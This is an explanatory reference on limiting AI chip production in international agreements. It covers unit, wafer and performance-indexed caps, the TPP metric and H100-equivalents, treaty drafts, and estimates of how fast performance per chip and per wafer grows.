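# How limits on AI chip production loosen as chips improve, and how to index them to performance

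## What a limit on AI chips can count

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. In this reference, "chip" means one such processor as a finished package. Companies train and run the largest models on many thousands of chips at once, and only a few firms can make these chips, so several proposals for international agreements on AI focus on hardware. Some would limit chip production. Drafters can set such a limit in chips, silicon wafers or computing performance, and the unit they choose largely determines how much computing power the limit still allows a few years later.

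### From wafer to server

A chip starts as part of a silicon wafer, a disc about 30 centimetres across. Each wafer that enters a fabrication plant, or fab, counts as one wafer start. Over the following months, the fab builds circuits layer by layer, repeating the same rectangular design across the wafer. Several dozen copies of a large AI processor fit on one wafer. The wafer is then tested and sawn into separate pieces called dies. Some dies have defects, so the number of working dies depends on both the fab's skill and the number of wafers.

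Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A packaging plant mounts one or more processor dies and several HBM stacks on a common base, and buyers order the resulting package as a chip. After a final test, an assembler builds the chips into servers, which a data centre operator installs.

An inspector could count at any of these points and would get a different number at each. At the fab, they would count wafer starts, before anyone knows how many dies will work. After wafer testing, they would count working dies. At the packaging plant, they would count finished chips, so a chip with two processor dies would count once. They could count the same chips again at server assembly and installation, and record their serial numbers and location.

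The early counts are practical because only a few companies make the parts. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processor dies and also dominates packaging, while three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make all the high-bandwidth memory. Scher and Thiergart estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that inspectors would have to watch fewer than 20 fabs. China's emerging domestic supply chain complicates the counting, but so far only modestly.

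AI chips are easier to tell from other chips at the end of production than at the start, because the same processes also produce smartphone chips. The treaty notes on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the danger of superintelligent AI, identify AI chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits. A wafer in the fab has no HBM attached yet. Anyone counting wafer starts must therefore know which design each wafer carries, which requires access to the fab's records or to the designs themselves.

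Chips are harder to count once they are in use. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site with 100 of these chips fits in a 12-metre container and has no cooling equipment that would make it recognisable from the outside.

### Three kinds of cap

A *unit cap* limits the number of chips that companies make, sell or import in a period. A *wafer cap* limits the number of wafers that fabs start for AI chips. A *performance-indexed cap* limits the total performance of the chips, so a faster chip uses more of the quota.

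Unit caps, wafer caps and performance-indexed caps give manufacturers different incentives. Under a unit cap, a manufacturer does best by making each chip as powerful as it can, if necessary by putting more silicon into the package. A wafer cap removes the gain from bigger packages, since the extra silicon has to come from the same limited number of wafers, but manufacturers still gain from better designs, denser circuits and fewer defects. Under a performance-indexed cap, a manufacturer that moves to chips twice as fast can make only half as many.

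Each kind can apply per year or cumulatively. A yearly limit of one million chips allows five million over five years. It doesn't cap the installed stock, meaning the total performance of all chips in service, which grows as long as additions exceed retirements. A cumulative limit sets one total for new chips, say five million, however long the agreement lasts. A manufacturer that expects much better chips in three years then has a reason to save part of its allowance for them. Neither limit covers chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide from the research institute Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner, so an agreement that tried to cap the whole stock would start from an uncertain baseline.

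### Measuring performance

An indexed cap needs an agreed measure of what a chip can do, and US export law supplies one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the agency of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, defines Total Processing Performance (TPP) as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third (D = A × B + C). Matrix multiplication is a long series of these steps. Data sheets conventionally count each step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula includes a 2. The speed printed on the data sheet is often 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, or of the longer one if their lengths differ.

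The regulator also adds up the results for all processing units on the integrated circuit, so splitting a processor into several smaller units does not lower its score. Most AI chips can work in several number formats, and the regulator uses the one that gives the highest TPP. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, but multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels that advantage. The bureau gives the example of a chip that reaches a TPP of 4,800, the main control threshold in the 2023 rule, with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

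For the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022 and which has become the standard yardstick, the sum is short. The chip performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The 16-bit format gives nearly the same result, since 990 × 16 = 15,840. Either way, the H100 is at about 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

The bureau counts only dense speed, which is a chip's speed when it carries out every multiplication in a calculation. Many accelerators can also skip some of the work when zeros occur in the data in a pattern that the hardware recognises. Manufacturers often advertise the resulting "sparse" speed, which for the H100 is double the dense speed and would give a TPP of nearly 31,700. A quota that mixed the two measures could be wrong by a factor of two. Because the bureau uses the highest dense rate that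 the manufacturer claims, an inspector can work from a data sheet instead of testing the chip in a laboratory.

TPP numbers are unwieldy, so most writers on the subject convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's performance by that of the H100. A chip with a TPP of 31,680 is two H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit floating-point format, or a TPP of 15,840. These two measures agree for the H100, but they can give different counts for a later chip whose designers have improved 8-bit or 4-bit speed more than 16-bit speed, so a treaty would have to specify which one applies.

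### Limits on chips and limits on training runs

Much of the debate about "compute limits" concerns the size of a single training run, the long computation that produces a model, rather than chips. Such a limit applies to the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the run. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) treats the total as a proxy for what a model can do and the speed as a measure of a cluster's capacity for large-scale training.

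In an example from the draft treaty, sixteen H100s working in 8-bit format at half their peak speed need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Chips twice as fast would halve these times, but they would not loosen a limit of 10²⁴ operations on a training run. Better algorithms do loosen such a limit, because they let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. A limit on chip production does not cap any single run, so an owner with enough chips or enough time can still train a very large model.

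Some proposals limit the computing speed of each facility. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists a strict threshold of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second for Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and one of 10²⁰ for Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Those thresholds equal the combined 16-bit speed of roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. These limits don't loosen as chips improve, because they are set in units of performance, but they don't cap the number of such facilities worldwide.

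### Who has proposed a production limit

Proposals cap chip production less often than they limit training. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a production cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues list production quotas as part of a "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting dangerous training runs by restricting access to hardware. They describe rules on how many chips companies can produce or sell, which suggests a cap on the number of chips. Governments have so far used performance units mainly in trade rules, including the country quotas that the United States once defined in terms of total processing performance (TPP).

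The other proposal, by Scher and colleagues, is a complete draft treaty with commentary, published in November 2025. The four researchers are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Their draft is the most detailed available example of a production limit inside a larger agreement. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states to prevent artificial superintelligence until someone can build it safely.

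It prohibits some training and research outright. No one may conduct a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or further train an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first report it to the coalition's technical body and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Chips remain legal, but anyone who holds a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a declared and monitored facility. States have 120 days to bring such clusters into these facilities. The draft also states the threshold as 253,440 TPP and as 15,840 trillion operations per second. (The second number is also the TPP of one H100, but only because the threshold is 16 chips and TPP multiplies operations per second by their length in bits, here 16.) Because the threshold is set in terms of performance, it needs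 no adjustment as chips improve. One GB200 NVL72, a server holding 72 newer Nvidia chips, already exceeds it, and a future chip with a TPP above 253,440 would exceed it on its own.

Under Article VI, which covers production, inspectors would track every new AI chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory dies through testing, packaging and assembly to sale and installation. Plants where this tracking is not feasible would have to stop making AI chips, but all others could continue. Sales between member states would have a presumption of approval. The commentary mentions a ban on all new AI chips only as a fallback if monitoring and preventing smuggling proved infeasible.

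Under the article's last paragraph, the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The purpose is to keep any country from building up so much capacity that it could quit the agreement and race ahead. The paragraph gives no number or unit, and the council may choose to set no limit. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same monitoring regime and the same H100-equivalent but omits this paragraph.

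The rules for changing a limit matter as much as its initial value. The draft lets the head of the technical body change the training thresholds and the 16-chip line immediately if delay would be dangerous. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either council member can veto it. Evaluations of newly trained models would inform these changes, and a conference would review the whole agreement every three years. Only the council can change the production limit, and it acts by consensus, so a limit written in chips would stay at its original number until the United States and China both agreed to cut it.

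The website version restricts research into chip fabrication and into the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, which could make such cuts less necessary. If states enforced that restriction strictly, chips would eventually stop improving, and a fixed limit on the number of chips would also be a roughly fixed limit on computing power. Designs that were ready before the restriction could still raise average chip performance for some time. An agreement without such a restriction, or with one that lets some of this research continue, has to deal with chip improvement directly.

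Suppose the council settled on one million chips a year. If every chip is an H100, that quota allows one million H100-equivalents, a summed TPP of about 15.8 billion. Once the typical chip is twice as fast, the same quota allows two million. The draft's aim of allowing "replacement of aging chips" also becomes ambiguous, because swapping old chips one for one for chips twice as fast doubles the computing power of everything replaced. A wafer cap also loosens as designers and fabs get more performance out of each wafer. A fixed cap on chips or wafers therefore allows *g* times as much computing power each year as the year before, where *g*, the growth factor, is that year's performance per chip or per wafer divided by the previous year's.

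## Estimating how fast performance per chip grows

Published estimates of the growth factor for AI chips range from about 1.3 to 1.7 a year, although all of them start from manufacturers' advertised peak speeds. The estimates differ because analysts chose different chips, number formats and time periods. Anyone who writes a growth factor into an agreement has to choose these too, and should choose them to suit the chips that the limit counts.

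### Fitting a growth rate

The usual method assumes that performance grows by the same factor every year. On a logarithmic scale, such growth is a straight line:

ln P = a + b × t

Here P is a chip's peak performance, t is its release date in years, a is the starting level and b is the slope. The analyst plots every chip in the sample and finds the line that runs closest to the points. The slope gives both the growth factor and the doubling time T:

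g = e^b and T = ln 2 ÷ b

Most studies report the doubling time, which converts to a growth factor as follows:

g = 2^(1/T)

If performance doubles every two years, g is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. With only two chips, the analyst can calculate g without fitting, by dividing the newer chip's performance by the older one's and taking the nth root, where n is the number of years between their releases. If a chip is four times as fast as one released three years earlier, g is 4^(1/3), or about 1.59.

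A fitted line of this kind gives every chip model equal weight, whether the manufacturer sold ten thousand units or a million. That is reasonable for studying technical progress, but for a production limit, it also matters how many chips of each model are made.

### Why published estimates differ

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) covers 102 of Nvidia's data-centre processors from 2007 to 2025. It found that dense 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years, or grew by a factor of 1.62 a year. The factor was 1.69 when only the best chip of each year was included.

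*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 57 AI supercomputers instead of product lists. Each machine ranked among the world's ten fastest when it entered service, between the start of 2019 and March 2025. Performance per chip in these machines, again at 16 bits, grew by a factor of 1.6 a year (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 1.7). Over those six years, the dominant chip changed from Nvidia's V100 to the A100 and then the H100.

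Epoch AI found much slower growth across 45 accelerators from several manufacturers, released between 2010 and 2023. Their performance doubled every 2.3 years (uncertainty range 2.1 to 2.6), or grew by a factor of 1.35 a year (1.31 to 1.39). For comparison, Pilz and colleagues cite more recent estimates for AI chips in general of 1.28 a year for 32-bit arithmetic and 1.38 for 16-bit.

Much of the gap comes from the number format. Epoch AI's factor of 1.35 describes ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In 2017, Nvidia began adding Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply matrices and work fastest on shorter numbers. Epoch had 16-bit figures for such circuits on only eight chips, too few to estimate a trend, so its series excludes them. On average, a chip with these circuits was about eight times as fast at 16 bits as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. An eightfold gain would take about seven years at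 Epoch's rate.

Del Sozzo and colleagues do count this gain. They use 32-bit speed for chips made before 2016, which had no 16-bit circuits, then switch to 16-bit speed and finally to Tensor Core speed. They estimate that 16-bit circuits and Tensor Cores together raised performance about tenfold. Spread evenly over the 18 years of their sample, that is about 14% a year, and without it the annual growth factor would be roughly 1.4 instead of 1.62. Manufacturers can add dedicated matrix circuits only once, so a forecast based on the full 1.62 assumes that they will keep finding other improvements of similar size. TPP is less affected by this problem than raw speed because it largely discounts the gain from shorter numbers.

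Switching number formats between older and newer chips can also make the estimated growth rate far too high. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, compares the 16-bit speed of older chips with the 4-bit speed of newer ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this rate is nearly double their own, and that chips can't keep halving the length of the numbers they use.

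The choice of chips accounts for most of the remaining difference. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that surveys of many manufacturers give rarely used products as much weight as dominant ones. They argue that this weighting, together with the separate treatment of tensor arithmetic, is why some surveys find 16-bit growth 26 to 37 percentage points below theirs. Pilz and colleagues similarly attribute the gap between 1.6 and 1.38 to companies building leading supercomputers from leading chips. Neither kind of sample matches what a production limit counts, because a survey of models includes products that hardly anyone bought, and the ten fastest supercomputers leave out most of the chips that companies sell.

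### Performance by chip generation

A drafter can check the fitted trends against individual products in Epoch AI's open database, *AI Chip Sales*. It rates chips in H100-equivalents by their dense 8-bit speed, which converts directly to an 8-bit TPP.

| Chip | First shipments | H100-equivalents | TPP at 8 bits | Yearly factor since the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | June 2020 | 0.32 | 5,000 | – |
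| Nvidia H100 | October 2022 | 1.00 | 15,800 | 1.64 |
| Nvidia B200 | Late 2024 | 2.53 | 40,000 | 1.59 |
| Nvidia B300 | Mid-2025 | 2.53 | 40,000 | No gain at 8 bits |
| Google TPU v7 | Third quarter of 2025 | 2.33 | 36,900 | 2.5 (since TPU v6e) |

The B200 and B300 figures are for the versions that Nvidia sells in large server racks, which Epoch AI treats as the standard product. These versions are rated about 10% faster than the same chips sold singly. Part of the B200's advantage comes from having two processor dies in its package. The B300 matches the B200 at 8 bits but is much faster at 4. Del Sozzo and colleagues list it at 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 56,000. The US rule uses the higher of the 8-bit and 4-bit TPP figures.

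Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) is the main alternative to Nvidia's chips, but sources disagree on how much faster its seventh generation is than the one before. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports a peak of 4.6 petaFLOPS, or 4,600 trillion operations per second, at 8 bits. That corresponds to a TPP of 36,800, which is close to Epoch's figure. The same article calls the chip roughly four times as fast as its predecessor, while Epoch's 8-bit figures put the ratio at 2.5. The larger ratio most likely compares two different number formats.

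Over two full generations, from the A100 to the B200, Nvidia's performance per chip rose eightfold in about four and a half years. That is a factor of 1.6 a year, the same as in the supercomputer data, but the growth was uneven. Between October 2022 and late 2024, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best chip did not increase. The H200, introduced in 2024, mainly added memory. The B200 then multiplied performance by two and a half.

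Because growth comes in steps, the start and end dates of a short sample can determine the result. Comparing Nvidia's best chip in September 2022 with its best chip in December 2024 gives a growth factor of 2.5 a year, because those 27 months include the launches of both the H100 and the B200. Measuring from November 2022 to September 2024 gives a factor of exactly 1, because the H100 was the best chip on both dates. A negotiator who wanted a loose or a tight limit could defend either figure with accurate data. Measuring from one launch to another, over at least two generations, removes most of the freedom to choose dates that favor a particular result.

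Epoch AI's nine-year comparison of price and performance has a similar weakness. In it, the GB300, the rack version of the B300, delivers roughly 200 times the TPP of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which is growth of about 1.8 times a year. But the P100 came just before the first Tensor Cores, and the GB300 is unusually fast at 4 bits. The next nine years are unlikely to include both kinds of gain again.

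### The average chip sold

The best chip on sale shows what one buyer can get. The computing power that a cap on total production admits is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of the *average* chip, with each model weighted by its sales:

average performance = Σ (units × performance per chip) ÷ Σ units

The sums run over all models sold in the period. Epoch AI publishes quarterly estimates of both quantities for each model. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, Nvidia sold about 127,000 H100s and H200s at 1.00 H100-equivalent each, 17,000 H20s at 0.15, 347,000 B200s at 2.53 and 541,000 B300s at 2.53. Together these come to 1.03 million chips and 2.37 million H100-equivalents, an average of 2.30 per chip. The same calculation for four successive years gives the following averages, in H100-equivalents:

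| Third quarter of | All chips tracked | Nvidia only | Best chip on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No data | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 2023 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 2024 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| 2025 | 1.44 | 2.30 | 2.54 |

The average chip was well below the best one throughout, because companies also sold older models, small chips such as Google's TPU v5e (0.20) and chips that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. Nvidia's average fell between 2023 and 2024. The H20, which Nvidia built to stay within US export limits, had only 15% of the H100's speed and made up about a quarter of the chips Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2024. In the yearly best-chip column, AMD's MI300X replaced Nvidia's H100 in 2024, and AMD's MI355X was slightly ahead of Nvidia's B200 and B300 in 2025.

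Sales-weighted growth is even more uneven than growth in the best chip. Nvidia's average rose by a factor of 2.6 in the first year, fell by 9% in the second and rose by a factor of 2.9 in the third. Epoch AI finds the same pattern in performance per dollar, which depends on prices as well as speed. That measure grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300.

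The third quarters of 2023 and 2025 are fair points to compare when estimating a yearly rate, since each falls a little under a year after Nvidia launched a new generation. Between them, average performance per chip grew by a factor of 1.55 a year across all tracked chips and 1.64 for Nvidia's. The first figure is probably a little low, because the 2023 data cover only Nvidia and Google, while the 2025 data add AMD, Huawei and Amazon, whose chips pull the average down. With only Nvidia and Google in both years, the factor is 1.71. Starting from 2022 would raise Nvidia's figure to 1.9, but that comparison begins at the end of the A100's run and ends early in Blackwell's, so it includes two changes of generation in only three years.

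All of these averages rest on estimates, because most manufacturers don't publish unit sales. Epoch AI infers Nvidia's from its revenue, chip prices and comments to investors. Most of the 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate, but errors in the total number of chips largely cancel out of an average, leaving mainly errors in the mix of models. Nvidia's estimate can be checked against a figure from its chief executive, who said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 2.54 million. Raising the Blackwell count for the third quarter of 2025 to match would increase the average for all chips only from 1.44 to 1.50.

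The estimates for Amazon are the least certain and matter more. Epoch estimates that Amazon's Trainium2, which is two-thirds as fast as the H100, sold 575,000 units in the same quarter. Without those chips, the average would be 1.65. Whether an agreement counts such chips therefore affects the result more than a moderate error in Nvidia's sales does, so a drafter should define "AI chip" before estimating the growth factor.

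A binding unit cap would also shift the mix toward stronger chips, since every weak chip would take up a place that a strong one could fill. If all manufacturers had switched to the best chip on sale in the third quarter of 2025, the same number of chips would have delivered about 75% more computing power. The switch would take time, and some buyers would still want small chips for particular jobs, but the gain could arrive within a few years of the cap, on top of ordinary technical progress. Since this gain can happen only once, a drafter should account for it in the starting number rather than the growth factor, for instance by assuming that every chip under the quota will be as powerful as the best one available.

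Average performance per chip was still rising in later figures. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs through its supplier Broadcom reached roughly 800,000 chips and 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is an average of 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, compared with 1.0 for Google's chips a year earlier. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had started to ship Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had not recorded any sales of it by the end of its July quarter. Broadcom had also begun production shipments of Google's next chip, the TPU 8i, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* quotes Broadcom's chief executive as claiming that it performs at least as well as Rubin. That is a supplier's sales claim, but it suggests that performance per chip is about to rise again in two of the largest chip families. A trend fitted to sales up to mid-2026 would not include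 that increase.

### A low and a high case

The numerical example in later sections uses annual growth factors of 1.35 and 1.6 for performance per chip. Performance doubles every 2.3 years at the low rate and about every 1.5 years at the high rate.

Recent evidence favours the high case. The supercomputer data, the Nvidia product series and the comparison of two full generations all give about 1.6, and the sales-weighted averages for 2023 to 2025 fall on either side of that figure. The low case matches Epoch's long 32-bit series and is close to the 1.38 for 16-bit arithmetic from broader surveys. It would apply if chips kept improving but designers found nothing to match the one-time gains of the past decade.

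The two cases also correspond to different intervals between product launches. The B200 was about 2.5 times as fast as the H100. If chips improve by that much every two years, performance per chip grows by a factor of 1.59 a year. If it takes three years, the yearly factor is 1.36. A drafter who doubts the fitted trends can instead estimate how long the next few generations will take and how much faster each will be.

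Actual growth could fall outside these two figures. The confidence intervals of the underlying estimates extend from 1.28 for 16-bit chips in general to 1.7 for chips in leading supercomputers, so a wider test could use those values. Using a factor outside that range requires a specific reason. A higher factor would make sense for a cap on a single manufacturer that is catching up, as Google was when its performance per chip rose two and a half times in a year. It would also make sense if designers found another gain comparable to the Tensor Core, or if the agreement scored chips by their best format and manufacturers continued to favour 4-bit arithmetic.

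A growth factor below 1.35 would be reasonable if an agreement also restricted research into faster chips and inspectors could enforce that restriction. The treaty draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes such a restriction. Longer gaps between chip generations would also justify a lower factor, since a 2.5-fold improvement every four years amounts to a factor of only 1.26 a year. Export rules can also lower the average performance of chips sold by shifting sales towards slower models, but that effect disappears when governments relax the rules.

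A single launch or a flat year does not justify changing the growth estimate. Nvidia's record since 2020 includes a two-year standstill and a sudden jump of 150%, both consistent with long-run growth of 1.6x a year. Any proposal for a rate outside the range should be based on sales-weighted dense speeds in one number format, measured over at least two chip generations and between quarters at the same stage of the product cycle.

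## Estimating how fast performance per wafer grows

A cap on wafers loosens more slowly than a cap on chips, because part of the growth in performance per chip has come from extra silicon, such as the B200's second die. Over two chip generations, performance per wafer has grown by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.5 a year.

### From dies to performance

Epoch AI estimates how many wafers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use, and its method includes a formula for converting finished chips into wafers. The formula allows for two kinds of loss. *Die yield* is the share of dies that pass testing. *Packaging yield* is the share of packages that work after assembly, and when a package fails, its dies go to waste with it. Turning the formula round and multiplying by performance gives:

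performance per wafer = dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per package × packaging yield × TPP per package

The number of dies per wafer is a matter of geometry. Epoch assumes a 300-millimetre wafer with an unusable rim of 3 millimetres, which leaves a diameter *d* of 294. For a die with area *S*, a common approximation is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of one die. The second subtracts the rectangular dies that the round edge cuts off. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the H100's die at 814 square millimetres. The two terms are then about 83 and 23, so 60 whole dies fit on a wafer.

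Yields are much less certain, because manufacturers keep them secret. Epoch's method puts die yields on advanced processes at 50–85%, with large dies near the low end. The B200's dies are about 800 square millimetres each, and a separate Epoch AI cost estimate puts their yield at 40–70%, most likely 60%. The H100's die is almost the same size, and TSMC makes it on a closely related process, so 60% is a reasonable assumption for both.

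Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* offers a rough check. It considers a large Nvidia graphics processor that TSMC makes on the B200's process, and assumes 0.05 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 47 of the 68 whole dies on each wafer (69%) would be flawless. Nvidia may be able to sell a larger share, since manufacturers often switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

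Both chips use a TSMC packaging technique called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which joins the processor dies to their memory on a layer of dense wiring. The H100 uses an older version, CoWoS-S, with a yield of 95–99%. The B200 uses CoWoS-L, for which Epoch's cost estimate gives a yield of 65–95%. That range is wide partly because of early production problems that a design change fixed by late 2024. Yields then improved through 2025 but probably stayed below CoWoS-S yields. The calculations below use 97% for the H100 and 90% for the B200.

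### The H100, Blackwell and Rubin

With these values, one wafer of each chip delivers:

H100: 60 × 0.60 ÷ 1 × 0.97 × 15,800 ≈ 552,000 TPP

B200: 61 × 0.60 ÷ 2 × 0.90 × 40,000 ≈ 659,000 TPP

A wafer therefore supplies about 35 working H100s or 16.5 working B200s. From the H100 to the B200, performance per package rises by a factor of 2.53, but performance per wafer rises by a factor of only 1.19. These per-wafer results, and the growth factors derived from them, are this report's calculations from Epoch's parameters, not Epoch's estimates. The one million H100s in the example take about 28,600 wafers, which would make only about 470,000 B200s.

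The gain was small because Blackwell stayed on the previous generation's process. SemiAnalysis notes that it was the first generation of Nvidia's data-centre processors to do so, because of problems with TSMC's original 3-nanometre technology. Nvidia could not fit many more transistors on a die, so it used two dies per processor. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* lists 80 billion transistors for the H100 and 104 billion for each B200 die, an increase of 30%. Performance per die rose by a similar 27%.

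Rubin followed the more usual pattern. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that Nvidia moved to a 3-nanometre process but again used two dies of the largest size that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Rubin's dense speed is 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 140,000, 3.5 times that of the B200's rack version. The gain comes from 40% more processing units, matrix circuits twice as wide and a 25% faster clock (1.4 × 2 × 1.25 = 3.5).

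If Rubin's dies also measure about 800 square millimetres, and yields match the B200's, then:

Rubin: 61 × 0.60 ÷ 2 × 0.90 × 140,000 ≈ 2,310,000 TPP

The number of packages per wafer stays the same, so performance per wafer rises by a factor of 3.5, the same as performance per package. NVIDIA advertises up to 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for Rubin, but that figure is not for dense operations.

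Rubin's gain also depends heavily on the number format. The wider matrix circuits speed up only 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and Chu and colleagues estimate a 16-bit gain of about 1.6 times. The number of transistors also rose by 60%. More than half of the improvement in TPP per wafer therefore comes from devoting more of the chip to 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

Nvidia can make such a shift without a new process. The B300 has two dies on the same process as the B200, but its 4-bit speed gives it a TPP of 56,000, so a wafer of B300s has 40% more total TPP than a wafer of B200s at the same yield. SemiAnalysis attributes the gain to Nvidia reducing the circuits for longer numbers to make room for more 4-bit circuits.

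Nvidia's plans for the next version, Rubin Ultra, show how easily the number of dies per package can change. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026), market rumours pointed to four dies per package, but production was still planned for two, with no change in TSMC's total wafer starts. Four dies would have roughly doubled the performance of each package and halved the number of packages. A unit cap would therefore have allowed roughly twice as much total performance with four dies as with two, while a wafer cap would have allowed nearly the same amount with either design.

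### A yearly range

The table compares growth in performance per package and per wafer from one launch to another. It assumes that the A100, which also has one die of more than 800 square millimetres, had the same yields as the H100.

| Comparison | Years | Gain per package | Gain per wafer | Yearly factor per package | Yearly factor per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
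| H100 to B200 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.59 | 1.09 |
| B200 to Rubin | 1.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| A100 to B200 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 1.60 | 1.35 |
| H100 to Rubin | 3.9 | 8.9 | 4.2 | 1.75 | 1.44 |

The last two rows are the most useful for a forecast, because each covers two generations, one with a new process and one without. In these rows, performance per wafer grows by factors of 1.35 and 1.44 a year. The yearly factor of 1.75 per package between the H100 and Rubin is above the high case of 1.6 for unit caps because it includes the doubling of Rubin's matrix circuits. From the A100 to Rubin, the yearly factor per wafer is 1.52, but two of those three generations brought a new process.

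Yield assumptions matter most over short periods. If the H100's values stay fixed and the B200's yields are the worst in Epoch's ranges (40% for dies and 65% for packaging), performance per wafer falls by 43% between the two chips. With the best yields (70% and 95%), it rises by 47%. The true uncertainty is smaller, because two dies of similar size on related processes should have similar yields, and an error common to both cancels out when the chips are compared. If the die yields are equal, the B200's performance per wafer is between 0.86 and 1.26 times the H100's across the plausible range of packaging yields.

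A 25% error in relative yield changes the yearly factor by about 12% over two years but by only 6% over four. Rubin's yield is the least certain input in the comparison with the H100, because TSMC makes Rubin on a newer process. A die yield of 40% would lower the yearly factor from 1.44 to 1.30, and a yield of 70% would raise it to 1.50. Packaging yield matters less. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* reports a 98% yield for TSMC's largest CoWoS packages, and using that value for Rubin would raise the factor only to 1.47.

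An annual growth factor of 1.3 to 1.5, with 1.4 as the central value, therefore suits a wafer cap that measures performance by TPP. An agreement that measures 16-bit performance could use about 1.2, the H100-to-Rubin rate in that format. The higher figures depend on designers continuing to find gains like Rubin's wider circuits.

Rising yields can also loosen a wafer cap without any new chip. If a fab raises its die yield from 40% to 70% as a process matures, each wafer supplies 75% more working dies. Designers can get a similar gain by making dies smaller, because a defect then spoils less silicon. The technology newsletter xpu.pub estimated that if Blackwell's die yield were 45%, splitting each die in two would raise it to 64%. That would increase the working silicon per wafer by about 40%, although packaging four dies instead of two would cause some losses. A drafter should set the initial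 number of wafers using the yield that the process can reach at maturity. Otherwise the cap will loosen faster in its first years than the growth factor predicts.

### Which wafers to count

A cap on wafer starts counts wafers that the fab ruins, while a cap on finished wafers does not. Under a cap on finished wafers, the fab can therefore replace ruined wafers without using extra quota. It can also slow its last batches in December so that they count towards the next year. Starts are harder to manipulate, but the best public data are for finished wafers. Epoch derives its totals from TSMC's revenue, which TSMC records when it ships wafers. A drafter who uses those totals to set a cap on starts should add an allowance for wafers lost during fabrication.

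Either count can run well ahead of chip sales. Epoch assumes that a finished wafer takes about 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, to become a chip delivered to a customer. Chips can also sit in storage. Epoch cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. The H200 uses the same processor die as the H100, so those chips represent roughly 20,000 wafers that would have counted toward a wafer cap but not toward a limit on sales. An agreement that introduced a wafer cap would also need rules for wafers already in production and dies already in stock.

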